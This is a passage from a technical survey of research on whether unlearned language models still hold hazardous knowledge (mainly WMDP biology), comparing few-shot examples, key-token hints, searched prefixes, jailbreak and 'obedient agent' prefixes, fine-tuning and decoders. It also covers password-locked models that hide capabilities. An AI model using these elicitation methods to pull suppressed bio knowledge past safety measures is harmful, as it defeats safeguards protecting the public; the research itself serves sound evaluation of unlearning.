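| Zephyr, original | 62.5 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 62.4 | 61.5 |
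| Zephyr, NPO | 25.0 | 34.5 | 24.8 | 27.1 | 24.7 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 31.3 | 30.9 |

The best prompts recovered only part of the loss. Llama unlearned with NPO gained 11.8 points, compared with the roughly 41 that unlearning had removed, and the original Llama gained 6.4 points from the same examples. Multiple-choice questions about sociology, which contain no biology, accounted for 7.9 of the 11.8 points, while open questions from WMDP itself accounted for less than one point.

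In Zephyr with NPO, by contrast, the examples had to match the test in both topic and format to help much. Sociology questions in the same format added about 2 points, while WMDP questions added 9.5. The extra gain may come from recall, but shortcuts in the WMDP answer options could also produce some of it.

Pan and Wang also ran the models on all of MMLU, and the results make the gains look less like recovered knowledge of the target domain. Unlearning with NPO had cut Llama's MMLU accuracy from 57.4% to 28.4%, so the model had become worse at exams in general. Five sociology questions used as examples raised it to 37.4%, a gain of 9 points, slightly more than they added on WMDP biology. The examples seem to have repaired some of the model's general ability to take multiple-choice tests, which a tester who looked only at the target domain would have mistaken for restored knowledge.

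RMU did worse with examples from the target domain. Llama's accuracy fell from 27.2% to 24.7% on WMDP biology and from 55.2% to 23.0% on MMLU. The noise that RMU creates on target-domain text apparently carries over to the question that follows. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), which compares eight methods on WMDP, also reports that RMU withstood simple changes to the prompt. In the same comparison, putting filler text before the question brought an ELM model back to 57.3% accuracy, although the filler contained no facts about the subject and no solved examples.

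Pan and Wang restored more of the lost accuracy in Llama with NPO by asking it to reconsider its answers than by giving it five solved examples. After the model answered, they asked it to reconsider and give its best answer, without saying whether the first answer was right. Its accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 25.0% to 51.1%. The original Llama slipped from 66.9% to 65.5% under the same request, so the request does not simply help any model. Because it supplied no facts, no format and no clue about the options, the result is some of the cleanest evidence of suppressed knowledge in the literature.

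The effect was smaller in Zephyr with NPO, which rose from 26.0% to 35.7%, and absent in both RMU models. Pan and Wang suggest that the request triggers further reasoning that gets past shallow suppression, although the models could reply only with a letter and so could not reason in writing.

In another version, the model was told when its first answer was wrong and barred from choosing that option again. This hint removes one of the four options, so guessing among the other three would be right a third of the time. Llama with NPO was right 59.9% of the time, and Llama with RMU 36.8%.

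They also simulated an ordinary conversation, in which the model answered five questions and a scripted user confirmed or corrected each answer. This brought Llama with NPO to between 30.6% and 33.4%, regardless of topic or format. Stronger unlearning reduced the recovery in all these tests. It also made the models stop changing their answers when told they were wrong, so a score that does not rise may only mean that the model has become insensitive to its prompt.

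### Examples and hints about the same person or book

Most of these examples concerned other subjects, or other facts within a very broad subject. Benchmarks about famous people allow something closer to the Tarn Vela test, in which the examples concern the same narrow subject as the question. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around 200 well-known people about whom language models can already answer questions. Alongside plain questions, it has nine types of adversarial probe, each meant to elicit knowledge that unlearning has hidden. One type, the background hint, puts information about the person before the question, and another puts a single solved question about the person there.

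Jin and colleagues measured how much of the reference answer appeared in the model's reply. Their combined scores suggest that adversarial probes can restore some unlearned knowledge. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 31.6 on plain questions and 46.7 on the adversarial probes, whereas the original model scored 76.4 and 77.7. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft's smaller Phi-3 model. The unlearned model's score rose from 14.3 to 26.3, but the original's also rose, from 47.4 to 55.8, so the adversarial questions were probably easier for any model.

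However, these scores average all nine probes, so they do not show that hints work. When Jin and colleagues compared the types, they singled out commands to answer, encouraging phrases after the question, multiple choice, and reversed questions that describe the person and ask for the name as effective. They did not list the background hint or the solved question. Two of the effective types also change what the model needs to know, since a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among the options and a reversed question asks for a different piece of information. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses the same nine probes, so an overall adversarial score on RWKU remains poor evidence about any one kind of prompt.

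Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, tested solved examples separately by placing several questions and answers about the unlearned subject before each test question. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the reference answer. The "Who's Harry Potter" model's score rose from 0.568 to 0.770, compared with 0.973 for the original model. The score of a Llama-3 version trained to refuse questions about 30 famous people rose from 0.456 to 0.804, slightly above the original model's 0.794, so by this measure the examples completely undid its unlearning.

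The examples may not have needed to be about those people. Chen and colleagues also tried a prefix that told the model to act as a completely obedient agent, without any solved questions. With this prefix, the refusing Llama reached 0.805 and the Harry Potter model 0.779, about the same as with examples. Refusal training teaches a model to say that it does not know, and either prompt seems to have been enough to stop it from doing so.

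With gradient ascent on the same 30 people, examples lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.024. In many of the other tests, there was little to restore. After Chen and colleagues unlearned only ten people, the Llama models still scored between 0.754 and 0.868 without help, close to or above the original's 0.794. On TOFU, where unlearning had a large effect, examples typically changed the score by a few hundredths. The samples were also small, with 35 questions about Harry Potter and as few as 16 for one part of TOFU.

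### Hints that repeat words from the question

Solved examples and background text may bring in new facts. A hint that only points to words already in the question brings in very little. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, developed such a hint after studying which words a model relies on. For each token $x_i$ in a question $x$, they removed the token and measured how far the average log-probability of the answer $y$ fell:

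$$C(x_i, y) = LP(x, y) - LP(x \setminus \{x_i\},\, y).$$

Tokens with a large positive $C$ support the answer. Zhang and colleagues compared these key tokens before and after unlearning, on questions about BBC news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP biology. On the news questions, the unlearned models still relied on roughly the same tokens in 69.6% of the cases they got right, but in only 35.4% of those they got wrong. The difference was much smaller on WMDP, where the multiple-choice options already constrain the answer.

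FocusOnKey adds a short sentence to the question that tells the model to focus on certain key tokens. In tests of six unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, it recovered on average 51.2% of the supposedly forgotten answers on the news questions, 30.7% on the Harry Potter questions and 54.4% on WMDP. Sampling several answers to the question without the hint recovered 33.8%, 15.3% and 31.3%.

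The WMDP figure is the highest of the three but the weakest evidence. Zhang and colleagues tried different subsets of the key tokens. If a question counts as recovered when any subset works, a model has several chances at a four-option question. Three independent guesses would be right at least once in 58% of cases, more than the 54.4% that FocusOnKey achieved. The news and Harry Potter questions have open answers, such as the size of a pay rise, which are much harder to guess. Recovering 30% to 50% of those is a substantial result for a prompt that adds almost no information.

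Key tokens are less useful as hints to an outsider because they come from the model before unlearning, which Zhang and colleagues used to find the words that had supported the right answer. Someone with black-box access to only the unlearned model could try various words from the question, but would need the right answers to know which attempt had worked.

### Newer models and indirect questions

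In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the FocusOnKey test on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B with six unlearning methods, some of them more recent. They also wrote multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. For example, a question might ask which continent an actor's country is on instead of asking for the actor's nationality. Answering it requires the unlearned fact, but the question does not mention that fact.

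Recovery varied widely with both the unlearning method and the model. On direct questions, the FocusOnKey hint restored 95.0% of the forgotten answers in Qwen3-32B after gradient ascent, but only 0.9% in Llama after a method that acts on only the first tokens of an answer. FocusOnKey is meant to bring attention back to important words, so it is a natural fit for countering a method that shifts attention away from them. After that method, it restored 78.9% and 90.9% of the forgotten answers in the two smaller models but none in Qwen3-32B.

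Recovery rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much the model had forgotten, because some of the high rates come from models on which unlearning had little effect. Gradient ascent had lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on direct questions by only 17.6% of its original level, so the 95.0% recovery rate applies to a fairly small set of questions. Repeated sampling without a hint recovered 82.6% of them.

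FocusOnKey had a higher recovery rate on multi-hop questions than on direct ones in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and method. Unlearned models could also sometimes answer indirect questions without any hint. After unlearning by task vector, which subtracts from the weights the change made by extra training on the target text, Llama lost 63.5% of its accuracy on chains of two facts but only 27.6% on questions that reason backwards from a false consequence.

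Part of that difference may come from the format of the questions. One type gives the model several candidates and rules some out, so it has fewer to choose from, as in multiple choice. Even so, an unlearned model can lose the ability to state a fact when asked directly and still use the fact in an inference. Prompting it with solved examples of direct questions would not reveal this.

### Describing a face

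In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Lin, Jia and colleagues tested hints on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model that reads images as well as text. They unlearned the faces of three celebrities while trying to preserve seven others. Each hint described the person without naming them, for instance as a veteran football coach. The table shows how often the model correctly named the person in a photograph, without and with a hint. Of the unlearning methods, RMU updates the whole model, RAZOR and HFRU update the part that processes images, and SLUG changes a selected subset of the weights.

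| Method | Unlearned faces | Retained faces |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3% → 89.7% | 81.1% → 95.0% |
| RMU | 46.0% → 79.3% | 40.6% → 79.9% |
| SLUG | 4.3% → 32.7% | 21.3% → 57.9% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% → 15.0% | 40.3% → 65.6% |
| HFRU | 0.3% → 0.3% | 99.1% → 99.9% |

A hint raised the RMU model's recognition of the unlearned faces by 33 points and the SLUG model's by 28 points. It raised the original model's by only 12 points, so the hints did more for the unlearned models than make the task easier.

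But the hints helped even more with the retained faces. RMU had damaged the model's recognition of the people it was supposed to remember, and the hints raised that recognition by 39 points. SLUG and RAZOR show the same pattern. It is more likely that unlearning damaged face recognition in general, and that a description of the person made up for some of the damage, than that the hints lifted a suppression specific to three people. In that case, the unlearned faces should have gained more than the others.

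After HFRU, the model still recognized the retained faces almost perfectly, so there was no such damage to repair. HFRU adjusts how the model processes images so that its descriptions no longer contain the unlearned names. The hints restored nothing after HFRU, although it had not changed the part of the model that handles language, which presumably still held the facts about all three people.

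## Why examples often fail to restore knowledge that remains

A few-shot test gives a false negative when the weights hold the knowledge but the examples do not bring it out. To detect this, researchers need another way to find the knowledge without teaching the model the missing facts. They have fine-tuned models on unrelated text, searched automatically for prefixes that no person would write, trained separate decoders on a model's activations, and deliberately hidden capabilities in models so that they knew what was there.

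### A model that has collapsed

Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, unlearn GitHub code and abstracts of scientific papers over 100 successive requests. After accuracy on the forget set fell to zero, they compared several ways of restoring it.

| Yi-6B | Accuracy on the forget set | Distance from the original's activations |
|---|---|---|
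| Original | 78.90% | 0.00 |
| Unlearned | 0.00% | 31.66 |
| Unlearned, weights rounded to four bits | 0.00% | 32.21 |
| Unlearned, five examples from the forget set | 0.01% | 30.83 |
| Unlearned, reworded inputs | 0.03% | 29.14 |
| Unlearned, jailbreak prefix | 0.03% | 30.04 |
| Unlearned, then briefly fine-tuned | 78.21% | 1.04 |

Fine-tuning on the forget set shows the model the deleted text again, so Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned on an equal amount of unrelated text, which brought accuracy back to 65.66%. A tenth as much unrelated text had no effect, while a tenth of the forget set brought accuracy back to 67.28%.

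Even the 65.66% probably overstates what the weights had kept about particular abstracts. Accuracy here seems to count correctly predicted text, and a language model can score well on an abstract it has never seen. The evidence of retention is stronger for abilities that nobody tried to remove. In a run with slightly smaller training steps, unlearning cut the model's score on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, from 73.1% to 19.6%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 39.6% to zero. Fine-tuning on the abstracts and code raised the scores to 70.2% and 39.9%. Abstracts and code could hardly have taught the model that much about everyday objects and word problems, so the weights had kept these abilities through unlearning.

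The last column of the table suggests why the examples failed. Xu and colleagues ran the same texts through each model and averaged the activations in every layer. They projected these averages onto the two directions in which the original model's activations vary most, then averaged the distance between the models over all layers. Five examples closed less than 3% of that distance, while fine-tuning closed about 97%.

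Their simplified theory treats each layer's weights as $W_i + E_i$, where $E_i$ is the change that unlearning made. For an input $x$ and a network of $L$ layers, the output changes by roughly

$$\sum_{i} (W_L \circ \dots \circ E_i \circ \dots \circ W_1)(x) + \sum_{i<j} (W_L \circ \dots \circ E_j \circ \dots \circ E_i \circ \dots \circ W_1)(x) + \dots$$

The first sum contains the effect of each altered layer on its own, and the later sums contain the effects of several altered layers acting on one another's output. If the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the first sum dominates, and the output may be badly wrong while most of the internal processing still works. After large changes in many layers, the later sums dominate. Examples in the prompt change $x$ but not any $E_i$, so they pass through the same altered layers as the question.

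Zhang and colleagues similarly found that in models that had collapsed into producing nonsense, no word of the question influenced the output any more. They trace this to the forget loss, which penalizes common words such as "when" and "did" along with the names and facts it is meant to remove. If the words of a question no longer affect a model's output, solved examples presumably won't either.

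An outsider would rarely mistake such a model for a never-trained one, because a never-trained model can still do school maths.

### Four regimes of forgetting

The Yi-6B case belongs to one of four regimes that Xu and colleagues define. Let $E(\theta, T)$ be performance on a set of tasks $T$, with $\theta_0$ the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ the weights after a further brief round of fine-tuning. The two quantities that matter are

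$$\Delta_u(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_u, T), \qquad \Delta_r(T) = E(\theta_0, T) - E(\theta_r, T).$$

Forgetting is catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is large on both the target and the retained material, and non-catastrophic if $\Delta_u$ is small on the retained material. It is reversible if $\Delta_r$ on the target is close to zero, and irreversible if $\Delta_r$ is large. The table gives an example of each from Yi-6B. The forget-set figures are percent accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after fine-tuning.

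| Regime | Unlearning | Forget set | Retained text, before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, non-catastrophic | One request, gradient ascent with a retain loss | 78.9 → 71.0 → about 77 | 65.5 → 58.5 |
| Reversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, small steps | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 |
| Irreversible, catastrophic | 100 requests, gradient ascent, steps six times as large | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 |
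| Irreversible, non-catastrophic | 50 requests, changing only the most influential weights | 78.9 → 27.8 → 31.5 | 65.5 → 51.4 |

The labels are imprecise, and Xu and colleagues concede that exact thresholds are hard to set. In the first example, unlearning reduced performance on the retained text almost as much as on the target text.

Models in both catastrophic cases show a similar collapse on ordinary tests, but brief fine-tuning repairs only the reversible one. Their activations differ even before fine-tuning, with an average distance from the original model's activations of 11.5 in the reversible case and 133.2 in the irreversible one. Measuring that distance requires the weights of both models, so a tester with black-box access cannot tell a collapsed model that still stores the knowledge from one that has lost it.

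The fourth regime is what deletion should look like. It did not occur in the main experiments, where a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues produced it only after changing the method and fine-tuning on unrelated or retained text, never on the forget set. They call the result "seemingly irreversible", which is appropriately cautious.

They tried examples only on the reversible, catastrophic case, so their 0.01% result can't be used to predict what examples will do to a model that still works normally outside the target domain. An outsider would struggle to classify that kind of model.

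### Where examples fail and another prefix works

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, used models closer to that kind. They tested five unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B: RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and OrthoGrad, which adjusts each unlearning step so that it conflicts less with retained data. Before each WMDP biology question, they placed solved questions from WMDP itself, from high-school and college biology, or from a set of safe expert questions they had GPT-5.2 write on neighbouring topics. Like Pan and Wang, they scored answers by the probabilities of the four letters.

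They also used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which builds a prefix by repeatedly swapping tokens and keeping the swaps that work best. They used it to find tokens that make the unlearned model's activations resemble the original's. The same prefix goes before every question, so it cannot contain the answers to the whole test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | No examples | WMDP examples | School and college biology examples | Searched prefix |
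|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1 | 70.9 | 67.6 | – |
| Llama, RMU | 25.0 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 60.1 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 24.7 | 24.8 | 62.5 |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2 | 29.6 | 39.1 | 49.1 |
| Zephyr, original | 65.9 | 65.0 | 63.6 | – |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7 | 24.9 | 28.6 | 36.4 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 25.3 | 24.7 | 24.7 | 51.7 |
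| Zephyr, SimNPO | 45.6 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 41.4 |
| Zephyr, OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 26.6 | 28.8 | 47.4 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6 | 39.7 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

Llama with OrthoGrad is the clearest false negative in the table. Examples left it at chance, but a fixed string of tokens that taught no biology restored most of what the model had lost, without any change to the weights. A failed few-shot test therefore does not show that all prompts will fail.

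An outsider could not have found that prefix, though, because the search requires the weights of the unlearned model and the activations of the original. Diamant and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't require weights. One inserts a fake dialogue in which the model has already promised to comply, and the other leads up to the question over several turns. Neither lifted any of the Llama models above 26%. All of the black-box methods tried would have missed the knowledge in those models.

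Several of the scores near 24.7% are identical to two decimal places, and on the 100 safe questions about neighbouring topics, four of the five Llama models scored exactly 25.00% after either set of examples that Diamant and colleagues tried there. That is what one would expect if the examples had made each model answer every question with the same letter. Accuracy alone does not distinguish a model that is guessing from one that always answers "A", so the distribution of letters is worth recording too.

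The format of the examples may have contributed. In the sample prompt Diamant and colleagues print, the solved question has a written-out answer and no options, while the test question has four options. Pan and Wang's results for Llama with NPO showed how much such a mismatch can matter.

ELM is the exception, and the evidence on it conflicts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports that five WMDP biology questions from outside the test restored no knowledge in ELM or RMU models. Diamant and colleagues found that such questions raised ELM's score by 13 points on Zephyr but lowered it by nearly 4 on Llama. The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement, since ELM's score in their tests generally rose with more examples, then dipped slightly at the highest counts.

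The two sets of results agree about which prompts work best on ELM. WMDP examples brought the ELM version of Zephyr to 39.7%, questions on neighbouring topics to 47.1%, and ordinary school and college biology to 55.8%. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Hindi filler text brought the same kind of model to 57.3%, while English and Latin filler reached only about 39%. Hindi filler also brought four other ELM models to between 47% and 59%, so the effect does not depend on one checkpoint.

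This ordering goes against the simple hypothesis that examples from the target domain should help most. ELM makes a model predict like a novice on text that resembles the target domain, so an extra question about viruses may strengthen the suppression the tester hopes to lift. School biology or Hindi prose may strengthen it less because it resembles the forget set less. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would also explain why examples from WMDP hurt ELM on Llama while school biology helped.

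### Capabilities locked on purpose

We can never be certain what an unlearned model's weights hold. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) removed this doubt in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by suppressing capabilities themselves. They fine-tuned models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model.

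For the MMLU exam questions, each training prompt included a correctly solved example, so the model learned to answer badly even after seeing one. The lock therefore covered few-shot prompts too. A developer could do the same with unlearning, deliberately or by accident, by including exam-style prompts in the forget set.

Fine-tuning opened these locks easily. One solved problem was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, and a few hundred were enough for MMLU. In a toy experiment with very small networks, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not aim to measure prompting, and they warn that their models are poorly suited to such tests because nobody trained them to resist clever prompts. Opening a password lock with an example would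 therefore be weak evidence that examples can restore knowledge after RMU or gradient ascent.

Their definition of a hidden capability is still useful. A model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as one containing a French dictionary would for translation. This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since there may always be a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried.

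### Noise in the activations

RMU resists examples more consistently than any other method here, and recent work explains fairly well how. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, describe RMU's noise as a flood that makes it hard for later layers to reach the target knowledge. To test how much the choice of vector matters, they added a random vector to Zephyr's activations on target-domain text, which lowered its WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%. Adding a vector representing truthfulness instead lowered it to 28.2% and also made the model more truthful on a separate benchmark.

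Many different vectors can therefore hide the facts if the push is strong enough. Dang and colleagues also tried removing part of the signal instead of adding to it. Erasing the component along a random direction left WMDP accuracy at 50.2%, so pushing along such a direction hides facts that lie elsewhere in the activations.

Examples from the target domain seem to add to the disruption, as they did in Pan and Wang's tests. In Diamant and colleagues' tests, WMDP examples lowered the score of Zephyr unlearned with RMU by nearly 7 points, and examples from school and college biology lowered it by 3.

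A hint also has less to correct after RMU. On the news questions, Zhang and colleagues found that stressing the key words recovered 9.5% of the forgotten answers after RMU, compared with 83.3% after task vector. On the Harry Potter questions, the figures were 14.3% and 50.0%. RMU models still relied on much the same words as the original model in 56.9% of the news questions they got wrong, compared with 24.0% for NPO with ordinary training on retained text. Drawing attention back to certain words cannot help much if the model was already using them and the noise came later.

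The noise affects some questions more than others. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* reports that Zephyr with RMU replied with a letter to only 37% of the WMDP biology questions and got 39% of those right. On the remaining questions, comparing the letters' probabilities gave 25% accuracy, which is chance. Where the noise was weak, both the answer format and some of the knowledge survived. Examples that get the model to reply to the other questions will mostly add guesses, as they did for Llama with RMU in Doshi and Stickland's tests.

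RMU models can retain knowledge that linear probes miss. These probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the right answer off a model's activations, found nothing in RMU models either in the work that introduced RMU or in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small decoder on each layer's activations to write out whole answers, using part of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. The decoders reconstructed much of the sensitive content from RMU models where linear probes had found nothing.

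### Knowledge that the output layer does not read

The same decoders also found knowledge in models that had unlearned by training on outputs. For example, one question about a news article asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Llama-2-7B answered 2004 after NPO and 2000 after SimNPO, but a decoder attached a few layers before the end produced the right answer, 2005, for both.

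Reisizadeh and colleagues explain how a fact can remain in a language model's final activations without affecting its output. The model's last step multiplies these activations, $R$, by a matrix $W$ to give each token a score, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the fact appears in $R$ as a shift along some direction $v$, and $Wv$ has nearly the same value for every token, the shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and the probabilities barely change.

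Suppose a model gives the candidate years 1871, 1884 and 1902 for the Tarn Vela lighthouse scores of 1, 0 and 1 before it draws on the fact. Their probabilities are 42%, 16% and 42%. In an intact model, the fact might add 4 only to the score of 1884, the correct year, and raise its probability to 91%. If unlearning has changed $W$ so that the fact adds 4 to all three scores, the probabilities do not change, even though the activations still contain the correct year.

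The general result sets a floor under the information in the activations and a ceiling over the information in the output:

$$I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$S$ is the sensitive content, $Z$ is the next token, and $C$ is the text so far. $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. $\mu_S$ is the average shift along $v$ for given content, $N(\mu_S)$ is the spread of $\mu_S$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random fluctuation around $\mu_S$. $\varepsilon$ bounds how unevenly $W$ affects the tokens when the activations move along $v$. The lower bound depends on the earlier layers and the upper bound depends on $W$, so training can bring the upper bound to zero without reducing the lower bound.

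A prompt can change $R$ but not $W$, so examples help only if they lead the earlier layers to express the fact along another direction that the output step still reads. This may be why changing the question sometimes works when giving examples doesn't. Qian and colleagues argue that unlearning mainly blocks the direct route to a fact and leaves its links to other facts in place.

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, and the decoder results suggest that real unlearning produces similar models. These results are imperfect evidence, because a decoder trained on some questions about a set of news articles may learn things that help it answer the others. Running the same procedure on a model never trained on the articles would show how much this helps.

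*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found similar evidence in a much simpler setting. It studied networks that learn logical clauses, each of which researchers can trace in the weights. After researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored it. The fine-tuning moved the weights almost entirely along the line of the original erasure, mostly undoing it. Examples in a prompt don't change the weights, so they have no comparable way to undo an erasure.

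Reisizadeh and colleagues also tried to remove the knowledge their decoders could find. Their method, PARS, trains the model against decoders at several layers at once, so that less can be decoded from its activations. They then fine-tuned the PARS models on a little of the forgotten news text, and did the same with models unlearned by SAM, a method designed to resist such fine-tuning. The PARS models reproduced 61% less of the text word for word than the SAM models, but showed only 19% less knowledge of its content.

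## What the same examples do for models never trained on the domain

Examples in a prompt often fail to bring out knowledge that is still in a model's weights. The hypothesis also requires that the same examples do little for a model that never had the knowledge. Testing this requires matched models that differ only in whether they were trained on the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues released a family of models like this, called Deep Ignorance.

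### Filtered and circuit-broken versions of the same model

All of these models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly web pages, with a higher share of academic papers and solved tasks near the end. The target domain is the biology that WMDP tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biology, so even that model had less of this knowledge than most models of its size. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, scores 72%.

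The blocklist for the filtered models contained 6,178 terms, selected from the technical terms that Llama-3.3-70B extracted from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter dropped every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the final mixture. The weak filter differed only in the final mixture, where a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless, so the filter removed 5% of that mixture.

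To make the suppressed models, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which an opposing algorithm perturbs the model's activations to bring back the unwanted answers while the model trains to withhold them. They then gave every model 16 solved questions that were not in the test and ran this few-shot test three times.

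With the same examples in the prompt, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than the circuit-broken models, even though the circuit-broken models had learned the material and the filtered models never had. O'Brien and colleagues show the few-shot scores only in charts, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences.

Without any examples, the circuit-broken models already scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, although they scored slightly higher under cloze scoring.

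O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their WMDP scores, but the filtered models did not improve. If the articles had taught the answers, the filtered models would have improved too, so the circuit-broken models must have kept the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search that Diamant and colleagues used on other unlearned models, to find one string of tokens to place before every question. With this prefix, the filtered models scored lower on average than the circuit-broken ones, which also fits the hypothesis. The ranking was reversed with solved examples, which, unlike the search, do not require the model's weights.

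The researchers also applied circuit breaking to models that they had already filtered, which made them more resistant to the 16 examples. The examples had evidently been helping the filtered models somewhat, even though those models had little relevant knowledge to restore. Circuit breaking scrambles how a model processes text about the target domain, so it can block the use of general biology, clues in the options or facts in the examples, as well as recall. To an outsider, a model that is both filtered and circuit-broken would look like one that examples cannot help.

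### Why a filtered model scores above chance

The filtered models scored above chance without any examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained four of them, filtering the data at each of the two training stages with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier. The table gives their accuracy in percent without examples. The multiple-choice column covers 868 WMDP biology questions and the cloze column 1,076.

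| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the final mixture | Multiple choice | Cloze scoring | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 |

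A model guessing on 868 questions would score 25%, give or take about 1.5 points, so the filtered models' 34% to 37% is far above chance, though their cloze scores are not. A model could reach 33% on the multiple-choice questions by ruling out one wrong option each time and guessing among the rest, which cloze scoring does not allow.

Cloze scoring is also harder for models that know the material. The unfiltered model's score dropped 7 points without the answer options, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's dropped from 65% to 46%. A filtered model that scores near chance on cloze questions may therefore still know some of the material, but its score suggests that most of its multiple-choice advantage came from the options.

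A restoration test using the multiple-choice questions would also have only a small difference to detect. The unfiltered model scored 43%, 6 to 9 points above the filtered ones. If examples fully restored a suppressed model, it would outscore a never-trained model given no examples by only that much. The difference would be smaller still if the never-trained model also received the examples and improved.

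O'Brien and colleagues had already tried to remove questions that can be answered from the options alone. They showed three larger models only the answer options from WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. Llama-3.3-70B picked the right one 55% of the time, and the other two models 51% and 50%. Llama-3.3's training data ends before WMDP's release, so it had probably not memorized the benchmark. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the set. They classed these as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 for the stricter test in the table above.

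The answer options in the stricter set still contain some clues. Llama-3.3 answered about 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone, and only 405 of those were removed as shortcut questions, so it must have been right on about 291 of the remaining 868, or 34%. The filtered models, which did see the questions, scored 34% to 37%, about what a well-informed model can reach without them. The filtered models may still have used the questions, since Llama-3.3 is ten times their size and knows much more biology.

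One shortcut question asks what the RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses. The correct option is the only one in which the enzyme copies an RNA genome, so someone who understood the enzyme's name could answer without knowing anything about influenza.

The next table compares the unfiltered model with the two main filtered models on both kinds of question, again in percent and without examples. Small differences from the previous table come from separate runs.

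| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Stricter set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Filtered models got about half of the shortcut questions right, twice what guessing would give. But filtering lowered accuracy more on these questions, by 17 to 24 points compared with about 9 on the stricter set. If the shortcuts were purely stylistic, such as the length of an option, removing biology from the training data should hardly have affected accuracy. Many of these questions probably require enough biology to recognize that an option is false. Others may be easier questions about well-known facts.

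Some shortcuts require no knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark, which is higher than either filtered model. A filtered model that picked up this habit from its examples could therefore gain 5 or 6 points without learning any virology. In 16 examples drawn from the benchmark, the longest option would be correct in about 7, compared with 4 if length did not matter. The pattern is faint, but a prompt full of solved questions exposes any model to it.

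Another experiment on the filtered models points to the same weakness in multiple-choice tests. The researchers used 32 solved questions to optimize a perturbation of the models' activations, then applied it to the test questions. This raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well but did little under cloze scoring. The researchers suspect that the perturbation taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

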